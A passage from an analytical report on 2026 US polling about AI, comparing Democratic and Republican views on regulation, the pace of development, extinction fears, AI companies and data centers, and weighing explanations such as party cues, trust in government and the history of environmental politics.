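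The gap in these two surveys shrank from 24 points to 18 because Republicans moved further than Democrats. Some of the Republicans' 15-point rise may come from comparing two different panels. When Navigator Research repeated its own question, support for more regulation among all adults rose by 6 points between December 2025 and October 2026, to 66%. That increase is smaller than the 11-point difference between the Annenberg and USC totals.

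"Too little" is also hard to interpret, because it reflects both how much regulation people want and how they judge the government's record. A Democrat may choose it partly out of dislike for the Trump administration. When Navigator asked people directly whether they wanted more regulation, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans said yes, a gap of 13 points.

But the verdict on the government can't be the whole explanation, because Reuters and Ipsos also asked about people's preferences and found a larger partisan gap than Navigator did. Their six-day poll of registered voters, which ended on October 5, found that most wanted new regulations, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation.

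The 39% of Republicans who did not ask for more AI regulation do not necessarily oppose it. In Navigator's October survey, only 12% of all adults wanted less regulation, about a third of those who did not choose "more." The rest were content with the current level or had no answer. An industry lobbyist who counts that 39% as allies is probably including many people who have never thought about the issue.

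Independents' position relative to Republicans varies between surveys, and the results don't support the common assumption that independents fall halfway between the parties. In Navigator's survey, 56% of independents wanted more regulation, a smaller share than among Republicans. In both the Annenberg and USC surveys, 72% said the government had done too little, a larger share than among Republicans. This may be partly because pollsters define independents differently, and people who avoid both parties may also be more likely to have no opinion.

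### Speed

Two polls taken four months apart found very different gaps between the parties on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought it was, a gap of 5 points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported figures of 76% and 54%, a gap of 22 points, from AP-NORC's survey of 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28.

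Chance is unlikely to explain a 17-point difference between the gaps. The polls also recruit people differently, and 8% of AP-NORC's respondents said AI was developing too slowly, compared with 1% of YouGov's, so the samples or the wording may partly explain the difference.

The news had also changed. In September, the leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown, and Trump objected that this would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Republicans who said "too fast" in June were expressing unease, but by late September that answer meant disagreeing with Trump. This is probably the best explanation for the 12-point difference among Republicans, but confirming it would require the same pollster to repeat the same question.

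National totals do not show any of this. In February, 63% of adults told Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and in September AP-NORC found 64%. Opposite shifts by the two parties can cancel out, so a strategist who follows only the national number may miss an issue becoming partisan.

### Loss of control and extinction

Between a quarter and three-quarters of Americans appear to fear that AI could destroy humanity, depending on the question. In late September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quoted a Politico Poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 62% worried that AI might get out of control and endanger humanity's future. But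 in an ABC News poll, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction, and 27% called it likely in the June survey that Jain discussed.

These results are compatible. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can be concerned about it and call it a real possibility, but would not call it likely. The larger figures therefore measure how many people take the idea seriously, and the smaller ones how many expect it or nearly do. Advocates who want to say that "most Americans" fear extinction should say that most consider it a "possibility."

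On the high-risk question, 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans said yes. The 16-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is the same as on whether AI is bad for society. So fear of extinction does not seem to be unusually partisan, and Republicans may be choosing less alarming answers about AI in general. It is not a fringe view in either party, since roughly one Republican in four holds it.

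About eight in ten adults in Labow's survey said keeping AI under human control was an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. The parties agree much more closely on this than on extinction, perhaps because human control is a goal that almost nobody opposes and that requires no prediction. Quinnipiac also asked which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing so on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. A campaign about loss of control therefore starts with broad agreement on its aim, but with a public more worried about misuse.

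### Staying ahead of China

Republicans' clearest reason for going faster on AI is competition with China. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate economic growth and competition with countries like China as highly important aims for AI policy, while Democrats were more likely to say this about minimizing environmental harm. Politico similarly found that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries.

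How much the public cares about staying ahead in AI depends on what a question says would be given up for safety. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, while 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world (Lange, 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. But when Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind to reduce the danger to humanity, the public was split.

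People seem willing to accept slower progress but much less willing to let another country overtake them. An opponent of regulation would do well to talk about China and say little about innovation, which only about half of AP-NORC's respondents called highly important. But even fewer said that about competing with China. The issue seems to sway people mainly when a question sets it against safety, and most voters don't bring it up themselves.

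The title of Goddard's article attributes polarization to fear of China, which is a stronger claim than the finding quoted in the article supports. A single poll cannot show whether Trump's voters oppose a slowdown because they worry about China, or worry about China because Trump gives it as his reason for opposing a slowdown.

### AI companies

The Axios Harris Poll 100 scores the reputations of the country's most visible companies. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher by May 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. John Gerzema, chief executive of The Harris Poll, said that every AI firm in the group except Anthropic had "shifted to the right," after a decade in which Democrats had been friendlier to big technology companies.

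These gaps are differences between average ratings, not between shares of people. Pew found the same movement in shares of people. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By February 2026, the shares were 53% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats. The figure for all adults was 59% both times.

Anthropic's partisan gap was only 1 point, even though the company publicly fought the Trump administration over surveillance and autonomous weapons for part of the year. It ranked 15th of the 100 companies, and OpenAI ranked 68th. Axios noted that companies with smaller gaps generally scored better. This is partly arithmetic, because a company that one party dislikes can't have a very high average.

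Republicans have become the party friendlier to AI, but more than half of them still lack confidence in AI companies. In the USC survey, 71% of Americans did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centers, and Millman reports that most Republicans shared this view. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

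### Data centers

Opposition to data centers rose faster in 2026 than any other attitude described here. In December 2025, 32% of adults told Navigator that they opposed a data center in their community. By September 2026, 58% did, and the share who strongly opposed one had risen from 17% to 36%. Boudreau found majorities opposed in both parties (63% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans) and among independents (56%).

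The parties are much further apart on government limits. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans supported restricting the construction of data centers. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 26 points, compared with 10 on having a data center nearby. If the two polls are comparable, at least a tenth of Republicans would turn away a data center near their own home but do not support limits on building them. They may think towns should decide, or they may want the data centers built somewhere else.

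More Republicans favor action on data centers when the question is about regulating them rather than limiting them. In the USC survey, 69% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate data centers. People who say this may be thinking of electricity prices or water permits, whereas a "limit" means building fewer data centers.

### How the parties can agree and still differ

The table below collects the main results. Gaps are Democrats minus Republicans, in percentage points.

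| Answer | Poll | Dem. | Ind. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | Pew Research Center, June 2025, 5,023 adults | 51% | | 50% | 1 |
| AI risky for society (top two answers) | Wisconsin, in Eom and colleagues, October 2025, 2,519 adults | 49% | 50% | 47% | 2 |
| More anxious than hopeful | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 46% | 39% | 34% | 12 |
| AI bad for society | ABC News, October 2026 | 63% | 58% | 47% | 16 |
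| High risk of human extinction | ABC News, October 2026 | 40% | 34% | 24% | 16 |
| Want more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 56% | 61% | 13 |
| Support stricter regulation | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, October 2026, registered voters | 80% | | 61% | 19 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026, 1,330 citizens | 77% | 72% | 53% | 24 |
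| Government does too little to regulate AI | USC, in Millman, October 2026, 2,980 adults | 86% | 72% | 68% | 18 |
| AI advancing too quickly | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 71% | 59% | 66% | 5 |
| AI developing too quickly | AP-NORC, in Labow, September 2026, 2,140 adults | 76% | | 54% | 22 |
| Little or no confidence in AI companies | Pew Research Center, February 2026, 5,119 adults | 65% | | 53% | 12 |
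| Oppose a local data center | Navigator, in Boudreau, September 2026 | 63% | 56% | 53% | 10 |
| Support limits on building data centers | Reuters/Ipsos, in 商傳媒, October 2026, registered voters | 69% | 55% | 43% | 26 |

In Navigator's October survey, 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted more regulation. Journalists describe numbers like these as either bipartisan agreement or a partisan divide, and often both descriptions are accurate. If we pick one Democrat and one Republican at random, there is a 45% chance (0.74 × 0.61) that both want more regulation, a 10% chance that neither does, and a 45% chance that only one does.

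If we pick two Republicans at random, there is a 48% chance (2 × 0.61 × 0.39) that one wants more regulation and the other doesn't. So two Republicans are slightly more likely to differ on this question than a Republican and a Democrat. The 13-point gap between the parties is real, but small compared with the disagreement among Republicans.

On inequality, 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans see a high risk that AI will make it worse. At those rates, a randomly chosen Democrat and Republican would disagree 54% of the time, and two randomly chosen Republicans 46% of the time. A canvasser's best guess about whether a stranger sees this risk is yes for a Democrat and no for a Republican. On regulation, the best guess is yes for both, so knowing the person's party doesn't help.

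Some claims of a majority in both parties are uncertain because the Republican majority is narrow. It was 53% in Annenberg's survey and 54% on AP-NORC's question about speed, each with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the true figure could be below half in either case. The evidence is much stronger for regulation as a whole, where the October polls put Republican support at 61% or more. Limits on data centers do not have majority support in both parties. Majorities of both parties agree that the risk of extinction is not high, which advocates of AI safety rules seldom mention.

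Headlines about trends also need care, because both parties can grow more worried without moving closer together. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans had grown more concerned over the previous year about AI's effects on the environment. Later that month, AP-NORC found the parties sharply divided over whether the government should make environmental harm a priority.

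Naming politicians in a question produces a much larger partisan gap than any in the table. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was still the smallest across the eight issues tested.

### Divisions inside the parties

Men and women differ about AI nearly as much as Republicans and Democrats do. In Navigator's October survey, 45% of women and 34% of men were more anxious than hopeful, a difference of 11 points, compared with 12 between the parties. Among parents, the figures were 46% of mothers and 29% of fathers.

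Women's tendency to lean Democratic explains very little of the difference between men and women. Suppose women are 10 points more likely than men to be Democrats and 10 points less likely to be Republicans. With a 12-point gap between the parties, that would account for about 1 point of the difference (10% of 12). The other 10 points must come from men and women of the same affiliation giving different answers. At least one party must therefore have a substantial gender split, though this calculation can't show which party's is wider.

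In an ABC News poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those 40 and older. If people under 30 were 15 points more Democratic, party would account for only 2 or 3 points of the 12-point gap. Pew and the Wisconsin researchers also found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic.

Boudreau's results seem to contradict this, since people under 55 viewed AI more favorably than older people did (47% to 36%). This is probably because the younger bracket, which runs from 18 to 54, combines pessimistic students with people in mid-career who use AI at work. In the Wisconsin survey, people aged 26 to 35 were the most likely to expect large benefits from AI, though they also worried more about its risks than older people did. Boudreau's under-55 group was also divided by sex, with 58% of men viewing AI favorably, compared with 36% of women.

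Views of AI differ more by how often people use it than by party, sex or age. Navigator found that 58% of people who rarely or never used AI were more anxious than hopeful about it, compared with 26% of frequent users. Using AI may make people less anxious, or anxious people may avoid using it. Still, 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, so the industry cannot count on wider use to weaken support for rules.

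Republicans' views of AI differ only modestly by attachment to Trump. In April, Balara reported favorable views of AI from 57% of Republicans who identified with Trump's "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement and 53% of all Republicans. If MAGA supporters make up about 60% of the party, the share among other Republicans would be 47%. The 10-point gap between MAGA supporters and other Republicans is about as large as its margin of error.

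In Navigator's September survey, 53% of Republicans and half of MAGA Republicans viewed data centers unfavorably, despite Trump's support for them. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, a third of Republicans said his administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough.

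## Why party affiliation shapes views of AI

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2023, about as worried in 2025 and less worried by late 2026. Basic political values rarely change that fast, so values alone cannot explain the partisan gap. The biggest political change in those years was Trump's return to the White House. Researchers and pollsters have also looked at signals from party leaders, older views on regulation and business, beliefs about jobs and trade, rivalry with China, religion, and differences in who supports each party. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

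### Trust and control of the White House

In 2024, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely than Republicans to hold that view (74% to 61%), according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). The share holding it had risen 20 points among Democrats and fallen 9 points among Republicans.

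Pew's question about AI companies helps show how much of the 29-point swing is specific to the government. Republicans went from 1 point more doubtful about the companies than Democrats to 12 points less doubtful, a swing of 13 points. If those 13 points reflect a general change in how the parties feel about AI, the remaining 16 or so are specific to the government. This estimate is rough, because some Democrats may have lost confidence in the companies when their executives grew closer to Trump.

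The reversal was visible by March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration. That month, Pew Research Center asked a slightly different question and found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. But 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so, compared with a third of Republicans, so Democrats had not lost faith in regulators in general.

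A daily survey suggests that Republicans' support for AI overtook Democrats' before Trump took office. Since April 2024, *Support for AI Development* (Jones, 2024) has asked 11 people a day how much they agree with the statement "I support further development of artificial intelligence." Average support among Republicans passed that among Democrats in December 2024 and stayed higher through May 2026. Republicans could not have been reacting to the new administration's record on AI in December, because it had not yet taken office. Support in the whole sample was still rising that month and began to fall only around April 2025, so Republicans' support probably rose before Democrats' support fell.

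Jones hypothesizes that people may support powerful new technologies more when their own party holds power. The survey's respondents come from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. About 330 people respond each month across all parties, so December is only an approximate date for the crossover.

Trump's return is the best explanation for the reversal in trust, but Pew's figures don't show how it had this effect. Some people may treat a question about "the government" as a question about the president, while others may be judging policy. A Democrat who wants strict rules has good reason to doubt an administration that sues states for passing them, and might feel the same about a Democratic president who did so. Party membership also changes, so people who left the Republican Party after 2024 are no longer counted as Republicans.

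Which of these explanations is right matters to anyone trying to win Democrats' support for a federal AI agency. Democrats might come to trust an agency that enforced strict rules under Trump if they are judging policy, but probably not if they are reacting to Trump personally. Pew surveys a standing panel, so it could check whether the same individuals changed their answers, which would at least rule out changes in membership. The next change of party in the White House will be a better test, because confidence should reverse again if it depends on which party holds the presidency.

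### Party cues and how to test them

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand on an issue, and supporters may adopt that position as their own. Cues affect people's opinions of a policy and their trust in whoever carries it out. For example, a Republican who has never thought about slowing down AI may start to oppose it after hearing Trump say it would help China.

Polls alone can't establish that politicians shape their voters' views of AI, because politicians also follow their voters. An experiment can, by randomly assigning people to one of two versions of a question about a policy, such as a federal law overriding state AI rules. One version describes the law, and the other adds that Trump supports it. Random assignment should make the two groups otherwise alike, so any difference in support larger than sampling error must come from the added words. Researchers analyze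 Republicans and Democrats separately, because Trump's endorsement may raise support in one party and lower it in the other. With 1,000 Republicans split evenly between the versions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so detecting a smaller effect requires a larger sample.

In two experiments on a hypothetical free trade agreement, Ma and Miles (2025) found that people's support fell significantly when they learned that their own party opposed the agreement or that the other party supported it. Many voters know as little about the details of AI policy as they do about those of a trade deal, so a similar result for AI would not be surprising.

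Experiments that do the same for AI policy are scarce, and the closest ones vary something else:

- Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, had 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy read a fictitious political statement about AI and automation, or no statement. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. They deliberately avoided any link to a real leader, so these are effects of arguments without a party cue.
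- Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, told some people that one party or the other had used AI deceptively, then measured their support for strict regulation. This tests reactions to misconduct, and a party can fake a video without having any position on AI rules.
- In Center for American Progress' *CAP Utilites and Data Centers Polling* (2026), the liberal think tank told people that "some Democrats" or "some Republicans" were proposing various data center policies. But each label came with a different policy, so the results can't separate the effect of the label from that of the policy.

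There is no good estimate of how many points a Trump endorsement raises or lowers support for an AI law. The best evidence from real events is a 12-point drop in the share of Republicans who thought AI was moving too fast, around the time Trump objected to a slowdown. But that drop comes from comparing polls by two different pollsters.

Cues have limits. Half of Trump's strongest supporters viewed data centers unfavorably in September despite his enthusiasm for them, probably for their own reasons, such as electricity bills. Republicans also hear conflicting cues. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, opposed Trump's efforts to preempt state AI laws and tried to pass an AI "bill of rights" for the state. Dean Ball, the lead author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, acknowledged in *Poll* that Republican voters "by and large are not buying" the idea that no regulation is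 best.

The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports that these voters oppose speeding up AI and would oppose Republican candidates who pushed for it. The institute campaigns on the issue, and voters often say they would punish a candidate over one policy but then vote for their party anyway, so the finding about their views on AI is more believable than the prediction about their votes.

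### Older views on regulation and business

The parties disagreed about how to regulate AI before national leaders had given voters many cues about it. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports a survey of 129 state legislators conducted between December 2021 and early 2022. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern, but 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted less formal oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself.

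Republicans also placed more importance than Democrats on listening to private companies about AI, while Democrats placed more on listening to academics and the federal government. Only about 2% of the legislators invited took part, including roughly 43 Democrats, so the 29-point gap on formal regulation has a margin of error of about 17 points. Even so, the difference is what people familiar with the two parties would expect.

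Views on government can explain why the parties share a worry about AI yet disagree about the remedy, but not why Democrats became the more worried party. Republicans disliked regulation just as much in 2023, before that change.

Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* reports that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict AI regulation, and that party made no significant difference after accounting for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. But ideology is a large part of why people choose a party, so controlling for it removes much of what separates Democrats from Republicans. Knowing someone's party adds little if their ideology and background are already known, but campaigners usually know the party and not the ideology.

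### Jobs and trade

People's beliefs about who will gain or lose from AI also differ by party. The main study of these beliefs is *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, which Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and colleagues published in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 2026. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians how AI would affect wages, hiring, prices and product quality, and whether it would replace workers or help them.

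*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) uses latent class analysis to sort the answers. This method assumes that the population contains a few hidden groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer, and finds the groups that best reproduce the patterns in the data. The paper names four groups: Complementers, who expect AI to help workers; Substituters, who expect it to replace them; Skeptics, who doubt that it will have the promised effects; and Uncertains, who don't know.

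Substituters were more likely to support automation taxes, heavy AI regulation and limits on immigration. Complementers preferred to help workers adapt through retraining or wage insurance. These beliefs also predicted how people voted, and the researchers concluded that politicians could easily exploit the divisions.

It is less clear which party would benefit. The Substituters favor taxes and regulation, as Democrats usually do, but also immigration limits, as Republicans usually do, so a populist in either party could appeal to them. The survey dates from November 2023, when Biden was president and Republicans were more worried about AI, so the links between these beliefs and party may have changed since. A single survey also can't show whether people choose a party because of their beliefs about jobs or pick up those beliefs from their party.

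Repeated surveys should help explain why party affiliation shapes views of AI. Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes a grant to Magistro for four surveys of 2,000 people over 18 months, partly to see whether Republicans' and Democrats' beliefs change differently.

Strategists sometimes expect AI to repeat the politics of trade, in which factory closures turned many workers against both parties' leaders. Magistro, Borwein and colleagues used the same 2023 survey in *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization* and found that people, especially Democrats, preferred AI to moving work abroad. Voters may find it harder to blame software than a foreign country. The survey predates Democrats' turn against AI, so this preference needs testing again.

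### China and religion

In March 2025, 80% of Republicans, 61% of independents and 53% of Democrats thought it was worthwhile to try to keep America's lead over China in AI, according to Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*. The poll came eighteen months before Trump used China as a reason not to slow down AI, so Republicans didn't get the idea from those speeches, though he had been warning them about China for a decade.

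The parties differ much less in their opinion of China. In Pew's survey from the same month, 81% of Republicans and 73% of Democrats distrusted China to regulate AI, a gap of 8 points compared with 27 points on keeping the lead. Many Democrats seem to distrust China without thinking that America should race against it.

Religion probably pushes Republicans toward caution. They are more religious on average than Democrats, and more of them worry about technology's effect on moral values. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that 60% of voters agreed with a statement about AI by Pope Leo XIV, compared with 44% for one by Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who criticizes AI companies. The statements differed in content, so the pope's authority may not explain the gap. Religion might help explain why Republicans were more worried at first, but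 it can't explain why they became less worried than Democrats.

### Who belongs to each party

Democrats and Republicans differ in age, education and occupation, which could explain some of the partisan gap. These differences explain the gap in AI use at work well. In data from Gallup's panel of workers, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work in early 2026. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that this gap was no longer statistically significant when they compared people with the same level of education. When they also compared people in the same occupations and industries, Republicans used AI more.

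Bloom and Makridis found no clear partisan gap in fear of losing a job to AI through 2025, but a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026. The parties' mix of jobs and degrees can't have changed much in a few months, so this small gap probably comes from changing beliefs. Democrats' greater anxiety is harder to explain because they use AI more, and frequent users are generally less anxious.

Axios suggested that part of the shift between the parties reflects young people's fears about entry-level jobs, because younger voters lean Democratic. Its own poll implies that this effect is tiny. Among Generation Z, 42% expected AI to harm their careers and wages, about 6 points more than among older people. If Generation Z makes up 20% of Democrats and 12% of Republicans, that difference would account for about half a point (8% of 6) of the 8-point gap between the parties.

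AI may also be changing who supports each party. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, estimated that local AI adoption raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in 2020 and 2024, partly by improving the local economy. If they are right, some people who benefit from AI are moving toward the party that increasingly dislikes it, which would tend to soften Democrats' views of AI over time.

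### Perceived risk and ideology in Europe

In Europe, researchers disagree about how much politics shapes support for AI rules. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries, including about 2,000 each in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly that it needs regulation. Neither their position on a left-right scale nor their trust in government made a significant difference.

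Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory proposals with randomly varied features. A proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if it put safety ahead of innovation. Across the full sample, people on the left and right shared this preference for safety, which was strongest among Germans, Britons and Americans.

This is good evidence that support for AI rules doesn't have to divide the left from the right, but weaker evidence that party doesn't matter in the United States. The analysis of who supports regulation pools all seven countries, including China and India, where "left" and "right" mean different things, which could blur any link with ideology. It also compares people who see the same amount of risk. If Democrats wanted more regulation only because their party had persuaded them that AI is risky, Democrats and Republicans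 who saw equal risk would support regulation equally, and the party's influence wouldn't show up in the analysis.

A German study, *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The study used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people to build a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers depend on which others.

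The researchers' model allowed politics to influence views of AI but not the reverse, so it can't show which came first. They also measured politics by the party people intended to vote for, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg used a left-right scale. Both results could be right if German voters take cues from their parties on AI and those cues don't follow the usual left-right order.

### Does AI have to become partisan?

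Party affiliation may shape views of AI because of how a two-party system works. Once voters care about an issue, candidates want a position that sets them apart from their opponents, donors and campaign groups choose sides, and supporters follow their leaders. If this is right, activists can do little about the partisan split except influence how soon it happens. In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked, so signs of the split should already be visible.

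People paid far more attention to AI in 2026, and a partisan gap in general attitudes toward it opened up, but it is still not clear that the parties moved apart on whether to regulate it. Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers* reports that 63% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans wanted more regulation in December 2025. By October 2026, the gap had grown from 4 points to 13. If both polls had about 1,000 respondents, a change that large could still be due to chance. Over much the same period, the gap on whether the government does too little seemed to narrow.

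Battiston and colleagues think politicians have little to gain from making AI a partisan issue, because parties look for issues that divide voters and stir up their own side. In their experiment, a pessimistic statement had the most effect on people who started out positive about AI and automation, and an optimistic one had the most effect on people who started out negative, so political argument brought opinions closer together. Reading an optimistic or balanced statement also made people about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. The researchers' conclusion was a fair description of 2024, but the argument that polarization is inevitable depends on party labels, which the statements in the experiment didn't include.

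Saunders argues in *AIPolitics 18* that AI may also divide each party internally. Saunders places voters on a map with economic views on one axis and social views on the other. In 1960, the line between the two parties' supporters mainly separated the economic left from the economic right, and by 1996 it had rotated as cultural issues became more important. An issue that splits voters on both sides of the current line would be hard for either party to claim as its own. Distrust of powerful people could make AI such an issue, since 64% of Americans told Blue Rose that the country is rigged for the elite.

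State legislatures offer the most detailed evidence of how an AI bill becomes partisan. Jacobson and colleagues followed four bills that became law between 2019 and 2022:

| Bill | What it did | How legislators voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened software used in bail decisions to public inspection | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019, amended 2021 | Required employers to tell applicants about AI analysis of video interviews, and later to report data on race | Support from both parties, then some Republican opposition |
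| Colorado, 2021 | Required insurers to test their pricing systems for discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Some Republican support |

In Idaho, supporters first presented the bill as a protection against racial bias, and opponents denied there was a problem. The Republican sponsor then dropped a requirement to show that the software was free of bias and kept the part about transparency. In Colorado, civil rights and consumer groups argued against the insurance industry in 2021, and no academics testified. A year later, six academics spoke in favor of the facial recognition bill. It won Republican votes even though a pause on purchases is stricter than self-testing.

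Jacobson and colleagues conclude that bills divide the parties when they involve problems the parties already fight about, use tools that expand government, rely on witnesses one party distrusts, or fall within a policy area that is already partisan, such as civil rights. Advocates can sometimes choose a less divisive area for their bill, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping." The study covered only four laws, too few to show which factor matters most, and excluded bills that failed. But the two Colorado votes, held a year apart, are difficult to reconcile with the idea that AI bills become partisan whatever their supporters do.

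### The environmental comparison

Advocates of AI safety often cite environmental politics as a warning. The environment was still a bipartisan issue in the 1980s but is now among the most partisan in the country. AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* argues that this was not inevitable. Environmental groups allied themselves with Al Gore and the Democrats and did not seek similar allies among rising Republicans. The groups and their allies also lost fights over badly designed measures, including a 1993 energy tax and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, and gave opponents something to rally against. The author considers the choices of fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks more blameworthy.

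The partisan split over climate change took years to develop. In 1995, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted skepticism about climate change. One view is that AI safety today resembles climate change in the 1980s, with broad public sympathy and few settled opinions.

The comparison with environmental politics works well for local issues. AI Impacts notes that environmental politics was less partisan when it was about smog in Los Angeles or a burning river in Ohio, and became more partisan after activists turned to the global climate. Data centers follow the same pattern, since the parties disagree much less about having one nearby than about limiting construction in general.

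The comparison with climate change works less well for industry and political leadership. Oil and coal companies had long-standing ties to Republican states, whereas until recently voters saw big technology companies as friendlier to Democrats. AI companies also disagree with one another about regulation, so neither party can simply adopt "the industry's" position. Gore made climate policy look like a Democratic cause, but the strongest cue on AI has come from a Republican president who opposes strict rules. Safety advocates can't prevent that cue by choosing their allies more carefully.

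A deeper problem is that nobody can test how the 1990s would have gone with different alliances. The parties also moved apart on guns and abortion around the same time, which suggests a broader cause than environmentalists' mistakes. AI Impacts replies that the environment is less partisan in some European and East Asian democracies. That shows the subject itself doesn't force a split, but many of those countries have more than two large parties, so it is weaker evidence about what American activists could have achieved. AI Impacts also warns against relying too heavily on one case.

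### Low-profile lawmaking

Even if AI becomes partisan among voters, Congress and the states might keep passing bipartisan laws on AI issues that few people notice. American political writers sometimes call this "Secret Congress." When an issue is out of the news and party leaders have taken no position, legislators can work with the other side without angering their own voters or giving their opponents a public victory. For example, the 2019 Illinois law on video interviews left its House committee without debate or witnesses and then passed with votes from both parties.

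Laws that pass this way are often weak. Jacobson and colleagues suggest that agreement on mild measures such as notifying applicants may be a "pseudo-consensus," in which Democrats see a first step toward stricter rules and Republicans see a way to avoid them. One Illinois Democrat argued that notification alone could let employers justify using AI without dealing with discrimination. Low public attention also tends to help lobbyists, who still follow bills closely.

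Bipartisan lawmaking can also succeed on issues that draw public attention. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium on state AI rules after a fight that made national news. But a few months later, Trump pursued a similar aim by executive order. Sanders and Schneier argue that the order made the ideological lines on AI clearer because the president openly sided with industry lobbyists. Legislators can pass laws through quiet cooperation, but they have little control over when a president turns the subject into a public fight.

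## Estimating the views of states, districts and subgroups

A national poll of 1,000 people includes an average of two or three from each of the 435 congressional districts. State results can also depend on a handful of people. Clark, Halsey and Alvarez (2026), in *Data Centers Are Spooking Americans*, surveyed 2,187 adults and found that supporters of a state ban on data centers outnumbered opponents in every state except Wyoming and Alabama. Wyoming has about 0.17% of the country's population, so this sample would normally include about four people from there.

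Poll samples also shrink quickly when divided into subgroups. A poll with 330 Republicans might include only 33 Republican women under 35, and the margin of error for that group would be 17 points.

Strategists have three main methods. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) estimates opinion in a state or district by combining a national survey with census counts. Segmentation groups people by their survey answers instead of their party. Conjoint experiments measure which parts of a policy people care about most, which suggests what they might trade away. A campaign with enough money can also interview several hundred people in each district it cares about.

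### How MRP works

MRP assumes that people of the same age, education, race and sex think fairly alike wherever they live, then adjusts for differences between places.

The pollster first fits a multilevel model to the national survey. This is a regression that gives each group and each state its own adjustment, but pulls an adjustment toward the average when few respondents support it. A simple version for a yes-or-no question is:

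logit *y*(*c*) = *b* + *a*(age) + *a*(education) + *a*(race and sex) + *a*(state)

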